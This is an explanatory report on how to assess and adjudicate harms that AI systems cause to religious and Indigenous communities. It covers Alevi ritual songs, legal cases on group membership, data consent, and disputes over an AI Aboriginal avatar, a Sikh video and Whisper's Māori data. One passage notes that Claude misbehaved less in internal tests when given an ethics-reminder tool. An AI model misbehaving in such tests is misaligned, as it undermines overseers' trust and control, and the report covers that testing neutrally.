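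The choice of witnesses is the weak point, because associations tend to put forward confident speakers who share the leaders' view. Staff should also look for young people, people who have left the faith, and Alevis who enjoy seeing the semah at festivals, and interview them separately. Two readers can summarise each transcript independently to check whether they agree. A sincere witness may still be wrong about the cause, for example by blaming the chatbot for a booking that began with a tourism website.

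### Ranking, warning and compensation

The methods differ in whether they can help staff choose between two chatbots, decide whether to investigate further, or support a claim for payment.

| Method | Rank options | Raise a flag | Support compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people affected | Yes, if the same people rate every option | Yes | As evidence of gravity, but without a sum |
| Stated preference | Yes, if few people refuse to answer | Yes, when many refuse | Yes, if respondents accept the idea of payment |
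| Break-even analysis | Only whether a measure seems worth its cost | Yes | No |
| Community indicators | Yes, within one community | Yes | As evidence of change, but without a sum |
| 13-country survey | No | Yes | No |
| Benchmarks | They rank models' answers, not harms | Yes | No |
| Structured testimony | Seldom | Yes | As evidence of loss, but without a sum |

Only stated-preference surveys put a monetary value on the harm, and they are least reliable for sacred things. For harm to sacred things, a claimant would do better to combine testimony with indicators and leave the amount to a court or a contract.

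### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. The council is considering a voice service in Zazaki, and the supplier wants to train it on recordings that include the elders' secret ritual songs. Once the service is public, people could get it to reproduce the songs, so the harm would be irreversible.

Staff score each effect from −10 to +10, where 0 means no change, and give it a weight. They take the score for ritual life from 40 people who sing or look after the songs.

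| Effect | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money saved | 30% | +6 | +1.8 |
| Access to information and language practice | 30% | +7 | +2.1 |
| Privacy | 20% | −2 | −0.4 |
| Alevi ritual life | 20% | −9 | −1.8 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **+1.7** |

The total is positive, so a council that decides by weighted total approves the service. Another council rejects any option with an irreversible harm scored at −8 or worse, whatever its benefits, so it rejects the service without looking at the total. To reject the service, the first council would have to raise the weight of ritual life from 20% to about 33% and shrink the other weights in proportion, but the scores don't show which weight is right.

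Suppose staff survey other people about the songs. A random sample of 400 residents would include about three Alevis, and most of the others would see little harm. Staff could instead survey a random sample of 200 Alevis, but many of them would never have heard the songs.

| Who rates the harm to ritual life | Average score | Weighted total | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 residents | −1 | +3.3, approve | Approve |
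| 200 Alevis | −6 | +2.3, approve | Approve |
| 40 singers and keepers of the songs | −9 | +1.7, approve | Reject |

The threshold changes the result only when staff ask the people closest to the songs. Even the Alevi average could mislead, since a quarter of those 200 people might have scored the harm at −9 or worse. A council that adopts a threshold must therefore say in advance whose ratings count, so that staff can't pick a sample to get the result they want. It must also say whether an average or a certain share of severe ratings triggers the threshold.

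The supplier could also leave the songs out. The service's Zazaki would then be poorer, so the access score falls to +5, but harm to ritual life falls to 0 and the weighted total is +2.9. That is higher than the original version's total if the scores come from the singers (+1.7) or from Alevis in general (+2.3). If they come from all residents, the original version, which publishes the secret songs, has the higher total (+3.3).

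A threshold also has drawbacks. It gives 40 people something close to a veto, and anyone who wants to stop the service knows which score to give. It can also rule out every option the council has. If the last fluent Zazaki speakers were dying and only the ritual recordings could preserve the language, doing nothing would cause a severe and irreversible loss as well. The council would then have to ask Alevis which loss they could better bear.

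## Who decides whether a community has been harmed

In the ritual songs example, the result depended on whose scores the council used. An assessment needs an adjudicator, someone with the authority to choose whose scores to use, decide whether there is a harm and how severe it is, and say what the supplier must do about it.

### Seven possible adjudicators

| Adjudicator | Source of authority | What it knows | Likely bias | What it can order |
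|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier or council, assessing itself | Control of the system | How the chatbot works and how people use it | Towards launching on time | Any change to its own system |
| A regulator | A statute | The law, and company records it can demand | Towards harms the statute names, and government policy | Fines, corrections or withdrawal, if the law allows |
| A court | The constitution and statutes | What the parties prove | Towards existing rights and losses with a clear cause | Damages and binding orders |
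| An expert panel | Appointment for expertise | Research on the faith or on AI | Towards published sources and its members' own theories | Usually nothing |
| A body the community chooses | Members' votes or customary law | The practice from the inside | Towards its leaders' version | An end to its own cooperation, and more if a contract says so |
| An interfaith council | The faiths that join | Several traditions, mostly through their clergy | Towards large, organised faiths | Usually nothing |
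| A randomly selected citizens' panel | Every resident's equal chance of selection | What its members and witnesses know | Towards what the majority finds normal | Usually nothing, unless the council agrees to obey |

Suppliers usually assess their own systems. This is the fastest option, because a supplier that finds a mistake about the semah, an Alevi ritual, can fix it the same day. But the supplier also has to pay for every harm it finds, which gives it a reason to find fewer. A regulator doesn't have to pay for the harms it finds, but a government that defines the nation's values by law could use its regulator to enforce them.

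An expert panel may repeat the chatbot's mistake if its folklorist has only written about the semah as a dance. An interfaith council might give Alevis no seat of their own and let a Sunni association speak for all Muslims, which would decide the disputed question in advance. Random selection avoids favouring leaders but is likely to leave out small groups. In a city of half a million with 4,000 Alevis, a randomly selected panel of 20 has about an 85% chance of including no Alevi.

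### Who speaks for a group

If the community decides whether it has been harmed, someone must still determine who speaks for it. The Yindjibarndi have one legally recognised corporation but still split over the mining company Fortescue. Alevis have no single recognised body, and Austria has registered separate Alevi organisations that disagree about whether their faith is part of Islam.

A group's official membership rules can also exclude people who live by its culture. In *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the UN Human Rights Committee considered a complaint from a Maliseet woman who grew up on the Tobique Reserve in New Brunswick. When Lovelace married a non-Indian in 1970, Canada's Indian Act took away her legal status as an Indian, although a man who married a non-Indian kept his. After her marriage broke down, she returned to the reserve with her children, but she had no right to live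 there, and the band council gave registered Indians priority for new houses.

Canada admitted that the law needed reform. It argued that it had to define who was an Indian in order to protect reserve land, and that it could change the definition only after consulting Indians, who were divided about equal rights. Tobique was divided too, and dissident members there threatened to use force if anyone tried to remove Lovelace.

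The committee relied on Article 27 of the Covenant, which protects the right of people belonging to a minority to enjoy their culture together. It held that people who grew up on a reserve, kept their ties and want to maintain them normally belong to the minority, even if Canada's register excludes them. Lovelace could live in her culture with others only at Tobique, because no such community existed elsewhere. The committee accepted that a state may limit who lives on a reserve, but it found that excluding her was not "reasonable, or necessary to preserve the identity of the tribe". It did not rule separately on sex discrimination, although one member, Nejib Bouziri, thought it should have. The committee's views were not binding, and Canada did not change the law until 1985.

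The U.S. Supreme Court had left a similar exclusion in place in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978). Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, had married a Navajo man. A 1939 pueblo ordinance granted membership to the children of men who married outside the tribe but not to the children of women who did. Her children grew up on the reservation, and the trial judge found that her daughter Audrey and others like her spoke Tewa and were culturally Santa Claran. They still could not vote in tribal elections, inherit their mother's home, or claim a right to stay on the reservation after her death.

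The trial judge nevertheless ruled for the pueblo, reasoning that its people should choose which traditional values to preserve because they had to live with the choice. Overriding them, he wrote, would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". An appeal court disagreed, noting that the ordinance was recent and did not identify the people who were emotionally and culturally Santa Claran. The Supreme Court then reversed that ruling without deciding whether the ordinance was fair. It held that the pueblo was immune from the suit, and that Congress had let federal courts review such complaints only when a tribe detained someone. It added that tribal forums might be better placed to judge questions of custom. At Santa Clara, the tribal council held judicial power, so Martinez could now complain only to the body that had passed the ordinance.

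The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Canada's Parliament wrote the rule that excluded Lovelace, while the pueblo wrote its own membership rule. Outsiders have a stronger case for correcting a state's definition of a people than for correcting one the people wrote themselves, though this difference did little to help Audrey Martinez, whom the pueblo's rule excluded.

### Members harmed by their own group's rules

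The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that such cases are common. Many cultural rules concern marriage, children and the home, where they affect women most, and the leaders who negotiate for a group are mostly older men. She concluded that governments should not grant group rights without hearing from women, especially younger women. Critics replied that she treated minority women as victims of their cultures and was too easy on the majority's sexism. Her advice to hear from women still holds despite this criticism, since women who support a tradition can also say so.

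In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposes that a group and the state divide authority over the same dispute, so that women don't have to choose between their culture and their rights. In a divorce, a religious court might decide whether the marriage is over while a state court divides the property. If one authority fails to provide a remedy, the member can turn to the other. In Santa Clara, this might have let the pueblo decide who could take part in its government while another body protected the children's home. The weakness is that property and membership were closely connected there, and someone still has to decide how to separate them.

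Under Shachar's approach, the council would let Alevi associations say whether the semah is worship, but not decide whether a girl whose father is not Alevi may ask the chatbot about learning it.

### Dissenters, converts and people who left

Some Alevis hold that a person can only be born into the faith, while others welcome converts. If the council asks an association with the stricter view to name witnesses, converts will be left out. The test in *Lovelace* is a better guide because it is based on a person's ties and wishes, but it would have to be loosened for converts, who did not grow up in the community.

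The political theorist Chandran Kukathas holds that outsiders should generally not interfere with groups whose members are free to leave. Okin answered that this freedom is of little use to a girl with a limited education who would lose her family by leaving. For the same reason, assessment staff should not assume that everyone who stays agrees with the leaders. An Alevi who disputes the official account of the semah, for example, may have to face the people who wrote it at the next ceremony.

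People who have left a community know rules that outsiders never see, but their reliability is disputed. Bryan Wilson, a sociologist of religion, warned that former members tend to retell their past in a way that justifies leaving. Benjamin Zablocki, another sociologist of religion, compared accounts from people who stayed in a group with accounts from people who left, and found them about equally reliable. Believers also have reasons to flatter their community. Staff can use former members as witnesses to what happens in a community while giving them less say over what a rite means to those who still practise it.

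### Evidence that a community may not disclose

In South Australia in the 1990s, a group of Ngarrindjeri women opposed a bridge to Hindmarsh Island because of sacred knowledge that only women may hear. They supplied it in sealed envelopes for women to read. Robert Tickner, the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, had a female adviser read the contents, and in 1994 he banned the bridge for 25 years. A court overturned the ban because he had not considered the material himself.

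Other Ngarrindjeri women said they had never heard of this knowledge. A royal commission concluded in 1995 that it was fabricated, although the women who claimed to hold it had refused to take part. In 2001, after the bridge had opened, a federal judge who had heard from those women was not satisfied that anyone had made it up.

Secrecy makes ordinary checking unreliable. If an Alevi says she has never heard of a secret song, the song may not exist, or she may not be entitled to know it. An adjudicator can ask who may hear the song, who taught the claimants this restriction, and whether anyone mentioned it before the dispute began, all without asking to hear the song. The parties could also agree in advance to accept the report of a particular person whom custom permits to hear it. This would have avoided part of the problem at Hindmarsh Island, where the law required the minister to consider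 material that he was not supposed to read.

The elders could find out whether the supplier has used a recording by asking someone they trust to make a digital fingerprint of the elders' copy. The supplier would compare the fingerprint with its training data, so nobody at the company would need to listen to the recording. This method would find copies of that recording but could miss another performance of the same song.

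### Harm without a common forum

The supplier might have its headquarters in California and sell the same chatbot in Germany, Austria and Turkey. A German court could order a correction for users in Germany, but an Alevi in Izmir would have to bring a separate case. The UN Human Rights Committee hears complaints only against states, and only those that have accepted its complaints procedure, which the United States has not. Complainants must normally try their national courts first.

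The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies come closer to providing a shared forum. Governments that follow them maintain national contact points, offices where people can complain about a company's conduct abroad. These offices can offer mediation and publish their conclusions, but they cannot order the company to do anything.

One solution would be to send each dispute to the country where most of the affected people live. For Alevis that is Turkey, which the European Court of Human Rights has found to discriminate against them. Letting Alevis choose the country would protect them better, but an association could then pick the one most likely to favour its view on whether Alevism is part of Islam.

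### Consent, data and the power to refuse

Free, prior and informed consent avoids some of these problems by giving a people a say before the harm occurs. The main text on it is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007). "Free" means without pressure. The PKKP did not have this freedom when their contracts barred them from opposing Rio Tinto. "Prior" means before the decision, with enough time for the people to follow their own procedures. "Informed" means with full and understandable information about the likely effects. The people decide through their own representative institutions and may withhold consent.

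People disagree about whether a community can stop a project by withholding consent. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples forbids relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent. For new laws and for projects on their land, it calls on states to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent. Many governments read those words as a duty to seek consent, while many Indigenous organisations read them as a right to refuse. The Declaration was not written for religious minorities in general, so Alevis could use its consent standard as a model but could not easily claim it as a right.

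The CARE principles apply similar ideas to data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published them in 2019, partly in response to a standard for making scientific data easy to find and reuse. The letters stand for:

- **Collective benefit:** the people should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** they govern how others collect and use it.
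- **Responsibility:** users must show how their work supports the people's self-determination.
- **Ethics:** the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage.

If the council followed these principles for recordings in Zazaki, the singers' community could license them for a language service and forbid their use in a song generator. But the principles are voluntary, and they work best for a collection with a known source. They are much harder to apply to a sentence about Alevis that a company copied from the web along with billions of others.

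A general veto would be unworkable for a model trained on material from everywhere. If 1,000 communities each had an independent 1% chance of refusing, the chance that all would agree would be about 1 in 23,000. A veto over everything a model says about a community would also let its leaders suppress history, criticism and their own dissenters. If the supplier responded by leaving the community out, its members could lose the service altogether.

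A narrower veto is easier to defend. If the keepers of secret songs could refuse only the use of those songs, others could still write and argue about Alevism. Such a refusal is easier to honour before training, when a company can leave the recording out. After training, the company may have to rely on filters or train the model again.

### AI companies and religious leaders

AI companies have recently begun asking religious leaders for advice. Before the main round of meetings, the Catholic priest Brendan McGuire contributed to Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic's chatbot should behave, according to Brussels Signal's *AI firm Anthropic turns to Christian leaders for advice on AI morality* (2026). A participant writing for AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies, describes spending a day and a half at Anthropic's headquarters in March 2026 with fourteen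 other Christian scholars. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. OpenAI and Meta have also been in contact with the Vatican and other institutions, according to ifeng's *AI道德需要宗教帮助？* (2026).

A separate initiative, the Faith-AI Covenant, brings several companies and faiths together. Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives to its first roundtable in New York, which aimed for an eventual set of principles that companies would follow, according to CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). Later meetings took place in Paris and Nairobi. Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026) lists radicalisation, young people's development and the representation of African languages among the topics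 discussed in Nairobi. On December 3, 2026, the day before a fourth meeting was due in Singapore, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan still described the initiative as helping to draft an ethical framework.

These leaders have had influence but no evident power to decide. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says the company has met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and that the talks "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests. It mentions no vote or right of refusal. One experiment followed from a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task, and Claude misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests. Anthropic has not yet worked out how much of the improvement came from the reminder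 and how much from the pause.

Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part in the meetings, told Scientific American that the company seemed sincere, but that participants wondered what would happen to the information. His impression is good evidence about the mood at the meetings but weak evidence about the product. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, suggests judging companies by their actions and business incentives instead of their intentions. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told the Associated Press that the meetings are at best a distraction. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects that the meetings start from the assumption that companies will build these systems.

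Whom companies invite also affects what they hear. The anthropologist Webb Keane argues in Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) that treating religion as a "rule book" suits faiths based on scripture, chiefly the Abrahamic ones, and may distort those that do not see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. Alevis pass on much of their faith through songs and ceremonies, so a request for their moral principles could miss the semah, their ritual dance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. If population set the weights, a faith with ten million followers would contribute about 0.1%.

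Participants can have more control when the task is smaller. In Prasad and colleagues' image-model workshops, artists' feedback directly changed the training tools between sessions, though not the underlying commercial models. Religious leaders who advise on Claude's character contribute to a much larger task, but their influence is uncertain. Neither arrangement gives a community a place to complain that it has been harmed.

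### A workable division of labour

Since nobody in the table has both the knowledge and the power to handle a complaint alone, the council could split the work:

1. **Alevis describe the practice and the loss.** Associations, unaffiliated Alevis, converts and former members give separate accounts, and staff record where they disagree.
2. **The supplier discloses and repairs.** It provides test results and corrects errors by the contract's deadline, but does not rate the harm.
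3. **A panel of three decides whether there is a harm and how severe it is.** Alevis choose one member, the council chooses another, and those two agree on a third from outside.
4. **Elected councillors choose the remedy.** They must publish their reasons if they reject the panel's advice, and may not override a refusal to share secret material.
5. **A court or ombudsman hears appeals.** Alevis may appeal against their own representatives as well as the council.

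Suppose the associations say that the semah is always worship, while some younger Alevis are happy to perform it at festivals. Without choosing between them, the panel could find that the chatbot harms the community by describing the semah only as a folk dance, and propose an answer that explains the rite and mentions the festivals. If the same chatbot reproduced a secret song, the song's keepers could have it removed without convincing the panel that the harm is severe.

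One objection is that someone has to organise the choice of the Alevi panel member. If the associations choose, and they have 900 members between them, the city's other 3,100 Alevis have no say. An open election would need a list of voters, and hostile people could use a public register of a religious minority to target its members. Letting people declare themselves Alevi avoids the register but allows opponents to vote. The council might do best to invite nominations publicly, draw one at random from those with real ties to the community, and allow objections, though the member would then lack the legitimacy of being elected.

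Some Alevis may object that outsiders hold two of the panel's three votes on a sacred matter, and the trial judge in *Martinez* would have sympathised. Only Alevis decide what the rite means and control the use of secret material, but this only partly meets the objection. A secular resident may object that religious bodies should have no formal role in public decisions. But the panel decides about harm from the city's chatbot, and its findings do not bind any resident's beliefs or speech.

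The objection about cost is harder to answer. If the supplier's two hundred cities each set up panels for ten communities, they would need 2,000 panels and 6,000 members. If the cities were all in one country, they could share one national panel for each community, which would cut the number of panels to ten. But the Alevis of one city would then have to persuade panel members who had never seen how that city's cem house performs the semah.

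## Disputed cases involving AI

The council and its chatbot are imaginary, but real disputes over AI's effects on culture and belief include those about an invented Aboriginal wildlife presenter, an animated film about the Sikh Gurus, a speech model trained on Māori recordings, and a synthetic Māori voice. Māori speakers helped build the voice, and an assessor would rate each of the other three complaints differently.

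### An invented Aboriginal presenter

Jarren, the AI-generated host of the "Bush Legend" accounts, first appeared in December 2025. He introduces Australian snakes, crocodiles and birds, sometimes in body paint and usually to didgeridoo music. NITV's *No Mob, No Country* (2026) counted 92,000 followers on Facebook, 89,000 on Instagram and 25,000 on TikTok, and reported that many of them thought he was real. His creator, Keagan Mason, sold subscriptions for $2.99 a month. Filters on Mason's pages automatically deleted comments about the videos being AI-generated, according to Guenzler's *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* (2026).

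Terri Janke, an Indigenous lawyer, told NITV that the avatar "takes space from real First Nations voices". She said the risks of such uses of AI include economic loss and inaccurate portrayals. Tamika Worrell, who teaches critical Indigenous studies at Macquarie University, objected that the avatar claims cultural authority nobody gave it, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind ‘digital blackface’ controversy revealed as living in NZ* (2026). Corey Tutt, a Kamilaroi man who founded the science charity Deadly Science, raised concerns about AI images that resemble people who have died.

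None of these three news reports quotes an Aboriginal person who defends the videos. That is only weak evidence that Aboriginal people agree about them, because reporters covering a controversy look for critics. Viewers' praise is even weaker evidence of support, because many viewers did not know what they were praising.

Mason defended the series, saying that his characters do not represent any culture and that he had always labelled the content clearly. He also had Jarren tell critics to "scroll and move on". Guenzler found no AI label on the Facebook and Instagram videos, only a page description that called the content "digitally created". Meta, which owns both platforms, says it may require a label on realistic AI video and penalise people who omit it, but the videos often passed its checks.

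An assessor using an ordinary safety form would have caught beforehand the risk that viewers might copy Jarren and approach venomous animals, which Damian Duffy, a non-Indigenous nature guide, warned about. If the form had a row for identity, the assessor would also have recorded the deception. This part of the complaint is well founded, because followers believe they are learning from an Aboriginal man, and some may be paying for it. They would be misled even if nobody took offence, and the harm would be the same if the avatar posed as an Alevi elder. Correcting the deception would not stop anyone from criticising or reinterpreting Aboriginal culture.

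The claim about lost space is plausible, but nobody has shown that a real presenter lost viewers or income. An assessor could record the likelihood of this harm as unknown and compare the audiences of Aboriginal rangers before and after Jarren appeared. Worrell also argues that non-Indigenous people should not create Indigenous characters like this one at all. Applied generally, that principle would cover a novelist who openly invents an Aboriginal character, so it needs a stronger argument than the one against passing an invented man off as real.

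The assessor would also have asked about alternatives. Mason could have used a narrator with no claimed ancestry, since facts about crocodiles do not depend on who presents them. If he expected to lose followers that way, it would suggest Jarren's apparent identity was a large part of what he was selling.

Other fakes distort sacred art. Dirga (2025), in *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'*, examined an image of a figure about six metres high on a rock face in Western Australia. Facebook pages had presented it as an ancient painting of Wandjina, a creation spirit, but experts said it did not match the region's traditional art. The artists who sued in *Milpurrurru* over carpets that copied their work could rely on copyright, but a fake that copies no particular painting would probably not infringe it. EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First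 Nations Artists’ Control* (2026) notes that Australian law does not recognise Indigenous cultural and intellectual property as a separate right.

### An animated film about the Sikh Gurus

In May 2025, the Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee published a 25-minute video about Guru Gobind Singh, the last of the ten human Gurus who founded and led the Sikh faith. The video used AI-generated animation to show his early life, his battles with the Mughals and the loss of his four sons. According to ThePrint, Rathee also advertised a workshop on AI tools in the video.

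The main complaint came from the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), which manages many of the most important Sikh shrines. Its president, Harjinder Singh Dhami, alleged historical errors, but he objected mainly to any depiction of the Gurus. Free Press Journal's *SGPC Slams YouTuber Dhruv Rathee Over His AI Video On Sikh Gurus* reports that he called their history an "inviolable heritage" and wanted the government to take the strictest possible action. In 2003 the SGPC had passed a resolution against actors playing the Gurus, and in 2019 a sub-committee extended it to animation. The Akal Takht, the highest Sikh authority on worldly matters, and the Shiromani Akali Dal, a political party, joined the protest.

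Rathee took the video down within days. He said that many people had appreciated it and wanted it to stay, but that some viewers felt any animation of the Gurus conflicted with their beliefs (The Pioneer, *In soup for AI visuals of Sikh gurus*, 2025). Some who liked it may have been Sikhs. Film-makers have also tested the rule. In 2022 the SGPC tried to stop the release of *Dastaan-E-Sirhind*, a partly animated film about Guru Gobind Singh's sons.

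Assessors working beforehand would have found the SGPC's rule easily and predicted serious offence, but they would have had trouble naming a loss. Nobody had to watch the video, and no Sikh lost a place to worship or the freedom to teach the faith. If the video gave a wrong date or invented a battle, Rathee could correct that without removing the Gurus. A ban on animation would fail the test of whether people can still reinterpret the faith, because it would also apply to Sikhs who want to tell their children the story through animation.

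A Sikh who supports the ban could answer that animation is different from a history book because it gives the Guru a face, a walk and a voice that the artist made up. A child who sees it may picture that figure in prayer for years. That would be a change in religious practice and not just an insult. Nobody has tested whether this happens, but an assessor could still suggest a simple precaution, such as telling the story through landscapes and narration. In a related recommendation, Das and colleagues say that AI systems in Hindu settings should disclose their limits and avoid simulating sacred authority.

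Machine-written text in the OECD incident monitor's entry *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee Pulls AI-Generated Sikh History Video After Religious Outcry* (2025) classes the video's visuals as a violation of religious rights because the community considered them offensive. Human rights law contains no right to stop other people from depicting a religious figure, so a researcher who counted such entries as rights violations would be counting cases where people were offended.

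Other Sikh complaints about AI are stronger. Someone circulated an AI-altered video showing the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine, in ruins. The Tribune's *AI-morphed Golden Temple video* reports that people shared and viewed it thousands of times and that police opened a case against unknown suspects after the SGPC complained. Jaspal Singh Sidhu, who leads a Sikh organisation in Maharashtra, told Punjab Outlook that such a picture amounts to religious violence. The temple has also received threats, so worshippers might reasonably take the video as another one and stay away. That would be a loss even to Sikhs who were not offended. To meet the Rabat threshold test for incitement, a prosecutor would also have to prove the unknown maker's intent.

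Sidhu also condemned fake videos of Bollywood stars eating the temple's free communal meal. It is hard to say whom those videos harm, though the stars might object to them. An assessor who put all of these videos in one row called "insults to Sikhism" would give a possible threat the same rating as a silly joke.

The SGPC's most practical complaint, made to AI companies in July 2025, was about errors in text on Sikh history and Gurbani, the faith's sacred verses. The Tribune's *SGPC writes to AI platforms, raises concern over 'wrong' information on Gurbani* names ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini among the systems. A supplier can check a quoted verse against the scripture and correct it without taking a side on doctrine. Someone who recites a made-up line at a funeral has suffered a setback even if nobody notices.

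Religious authorities may also have to decide whether a video is genuine. In June 2026 the Akal Takht found Bhagwant Mann, the chief minister of Punjab, guilty of religious misconduct over a video that appeared to show him sprinkling alcohol on portraits of the Gurus. Its leader cited forensic analysis by two laboratories and called the video "neither AI-generated nor doctored", according to Prokerala's *Akal Takht declares Punjab CM guilty of 'religious misconduct'* (2026). *Punjab CM Mann rejects Akal Takht accusation of him 'Guru Dokhi'* (Bajwa, 2026) reports that Mann dismissed the accusation as political. The Akal Takht was in dispute with Mann's government over a new sacrilege law, and state elections were six months away. A council can accept a religious body's account of what an image means to believers while asking someone else to establish whether the image is real.

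### Māori recordings in a speech model

OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, in September 2022. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) report training it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. This included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language, according to Chandran (2023) in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*. That is about 0.2% of the audio, but more than the roughly 1,000 hours of Māori speakers in the archive of Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster that built its own Māori speech recognition.

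The reported amount of Māori in Whisper's training data may be too high, because the software that labelled the languages made mistakes. Radford and colleagues found that most of the 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh for translation were English. OpenAI has not published the recordings, so Māori cannot check how much of their language it took.

Members of Te Hiku's language technology project criticised the Whisper model in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They asked where the data came from and "who gave them the right to create a derived work from that data" (quoted in Willison, 2023, *8th February 2023*). Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, compared data to land and told Chandran that Indigenous peoples without control of their data "will simply be re-colonised".

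These critics do not reject the technology. Mahelona and colleagues call one model's ability to transcribe many languages ground-breaking, and Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told Chandran that generative AI can "absolutely assist" the revival of Indigenous languages. Māori institutions differ more over whom to work with. Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data, while the Māori Language Commission has worked with Google, and a University of Waikato team has accepted a Google grant.

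OpenAI did not respond to Chandran's request for comment. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, a user asked for new versions of Whisper without Māori in *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion started by mmitchell. Someone explained in a reply that only OpenAI had the recordings and could retrain the model, and suggested preventing Whisper from choosing Māori as its output language. That would not remove the recordings' influence on the model, and it would deprive Māori speakers of a tool that some of them may want. Another participant, writing as mahelona, asked only what data OpenAI had used, where it came from and how the company had obtained it.

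Te Hiku Media protects its data with a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Te Hiku's models use only recordings that people contributed with full consent, and contributors keep ownership. Others may use the data only for the benefit of Māori. Te Hiku's terms for Kaituhi, its transcription tool, also forbid using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. The licence turns the idea behind the CARE principles, that a people should govern the use of its data, into terms that a company can breach.

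However, the licence binds only people who get material from Te Hiku, so it does not cover a Māori radio programme that a company copies from another website. It also makes one broadcaster the judge of what benefits Māori, and another tribe might judge differently. Te Hiku can reply that its critics are free to record their own speakers and write their own terms, which OpenAI's method did not allow.

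An assessment of Whisper that looked only at accuracy would have measured the wrong thing, because accuracy can improve without resolving objections to how companies collect data. The best version in Radford and colleagues' paper scored 10.2 out of 100 for translating Māori speech into English, compared with 34.1 for Afrikaans. Telkom University's *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026), a reprint of an *IEEE Spectrum* article, reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity now all write standard Māori well. On an accuracy test, the harm would have almost disappeared, but Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, still objects that the companies "scraped all of that data with no input from us".

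The main issue is therefore ownership, and an assessor should have recorded a possible violation of Māori rights over their data, even without evidence of a setback. The entry would have listed each source of Māori audio, who had agreed to its use and on what terms, and marked the gaps as "unknown". Payment would address only part of the complaint, because Jones wants the communities to decide whether and how others use their recordings. The assessor would also have rated the release as almost impossible to reverse, because OpenAI let anyone download Whisper and cannot recall the copies.

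### A synthetic voice for one dialect

Keegan and Kingsley Eng, then a master's student, built a system that reads text aloud in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori. They worked on the principle that the people who speak the dialect must own everything used to make the voice. Keegan says that dialects tie the language to a place and an identity, whereas the large chatbots use the standardised form heard in schools and on national television.

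Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, agreed to be the voice, and the project paid her. She recorded 7 hours and 45 minutes of speech, including many rare words. Vowel length was particularly difficult because it can distinguish words in Māori, such as *keke* (cake) and *kēkē* (armpit). Eng got better results by converting the text into sounds before training than by giving the model plain letters. In a test, 68 fluent speakers correctly identified recordings as human or synthetic 65% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

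Nobody quoted in the Telkom University article says the voice harmed them, but its ownership is unsettled. Keegan says that it belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property law, but that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, because her ancestors handed the language down to her. He is discussing the model's guardianship with her three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, instead of releasing it publicly. Google gave the team money without setting conditions or taking a share of the ownership.

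Most of this account comes from the people who built the voice. The 68 listeners judged how the voice sounded, not whether they wanted it to exist, so the test does not show how many other speakers of the dialect welcome it.

An assessment done beforehand would have listed a likely benefit and a way to check it, such as whether more children use local words and pronunciation after a year. It would also have covered what happens when the free hosting ends, and whether anyone may generate new sentences in Katipa's voice after she dies. Her relatives might treasure them or find them unbearable. Settling these points and the guardianship before recording begins would be wise, since the three tribes could otherwise disagree about a model that already exists.

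Google formed a similar partnership on a larger scale when it worked with the Māori Language Commission, a public body, to make its Maps app pronounce Māori place names correctly. Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand* quotes the commission's chief executive, Ngahiwi Apanui-Barr, who hopes that people will say the names correctly once they hear them said correctly. The commission is the first guardian of the word list, and Google plans a wider group of custodians. This account is Google's own, and guarding a word list does not give Māori control of the app. But the commission approved the use and had a say in it, and nobody had offered either to the Māori speakers in Whisper's training data.

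### Why the outcomes differ

| Dispute | Loss that remains if nobody is offended | What is still unknown | What the maker did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal presenter | Followers misled, and perhaps viewers and income lost by real presenters | Whether any presenter lost an audience | Defended the videos |
| Film about the Gurus | None shown, apart from any historical errors | Whether the film changed how anyone prays | Removed the film |
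| Whisper | Māori control over their recordings | Whose recordings OpenAI used, and on what terms | Did not answer Chandran |
| Waikato-Maniapoto voice | None reported | Whether more people will use the dialect | Held back public release and approached three tribes |

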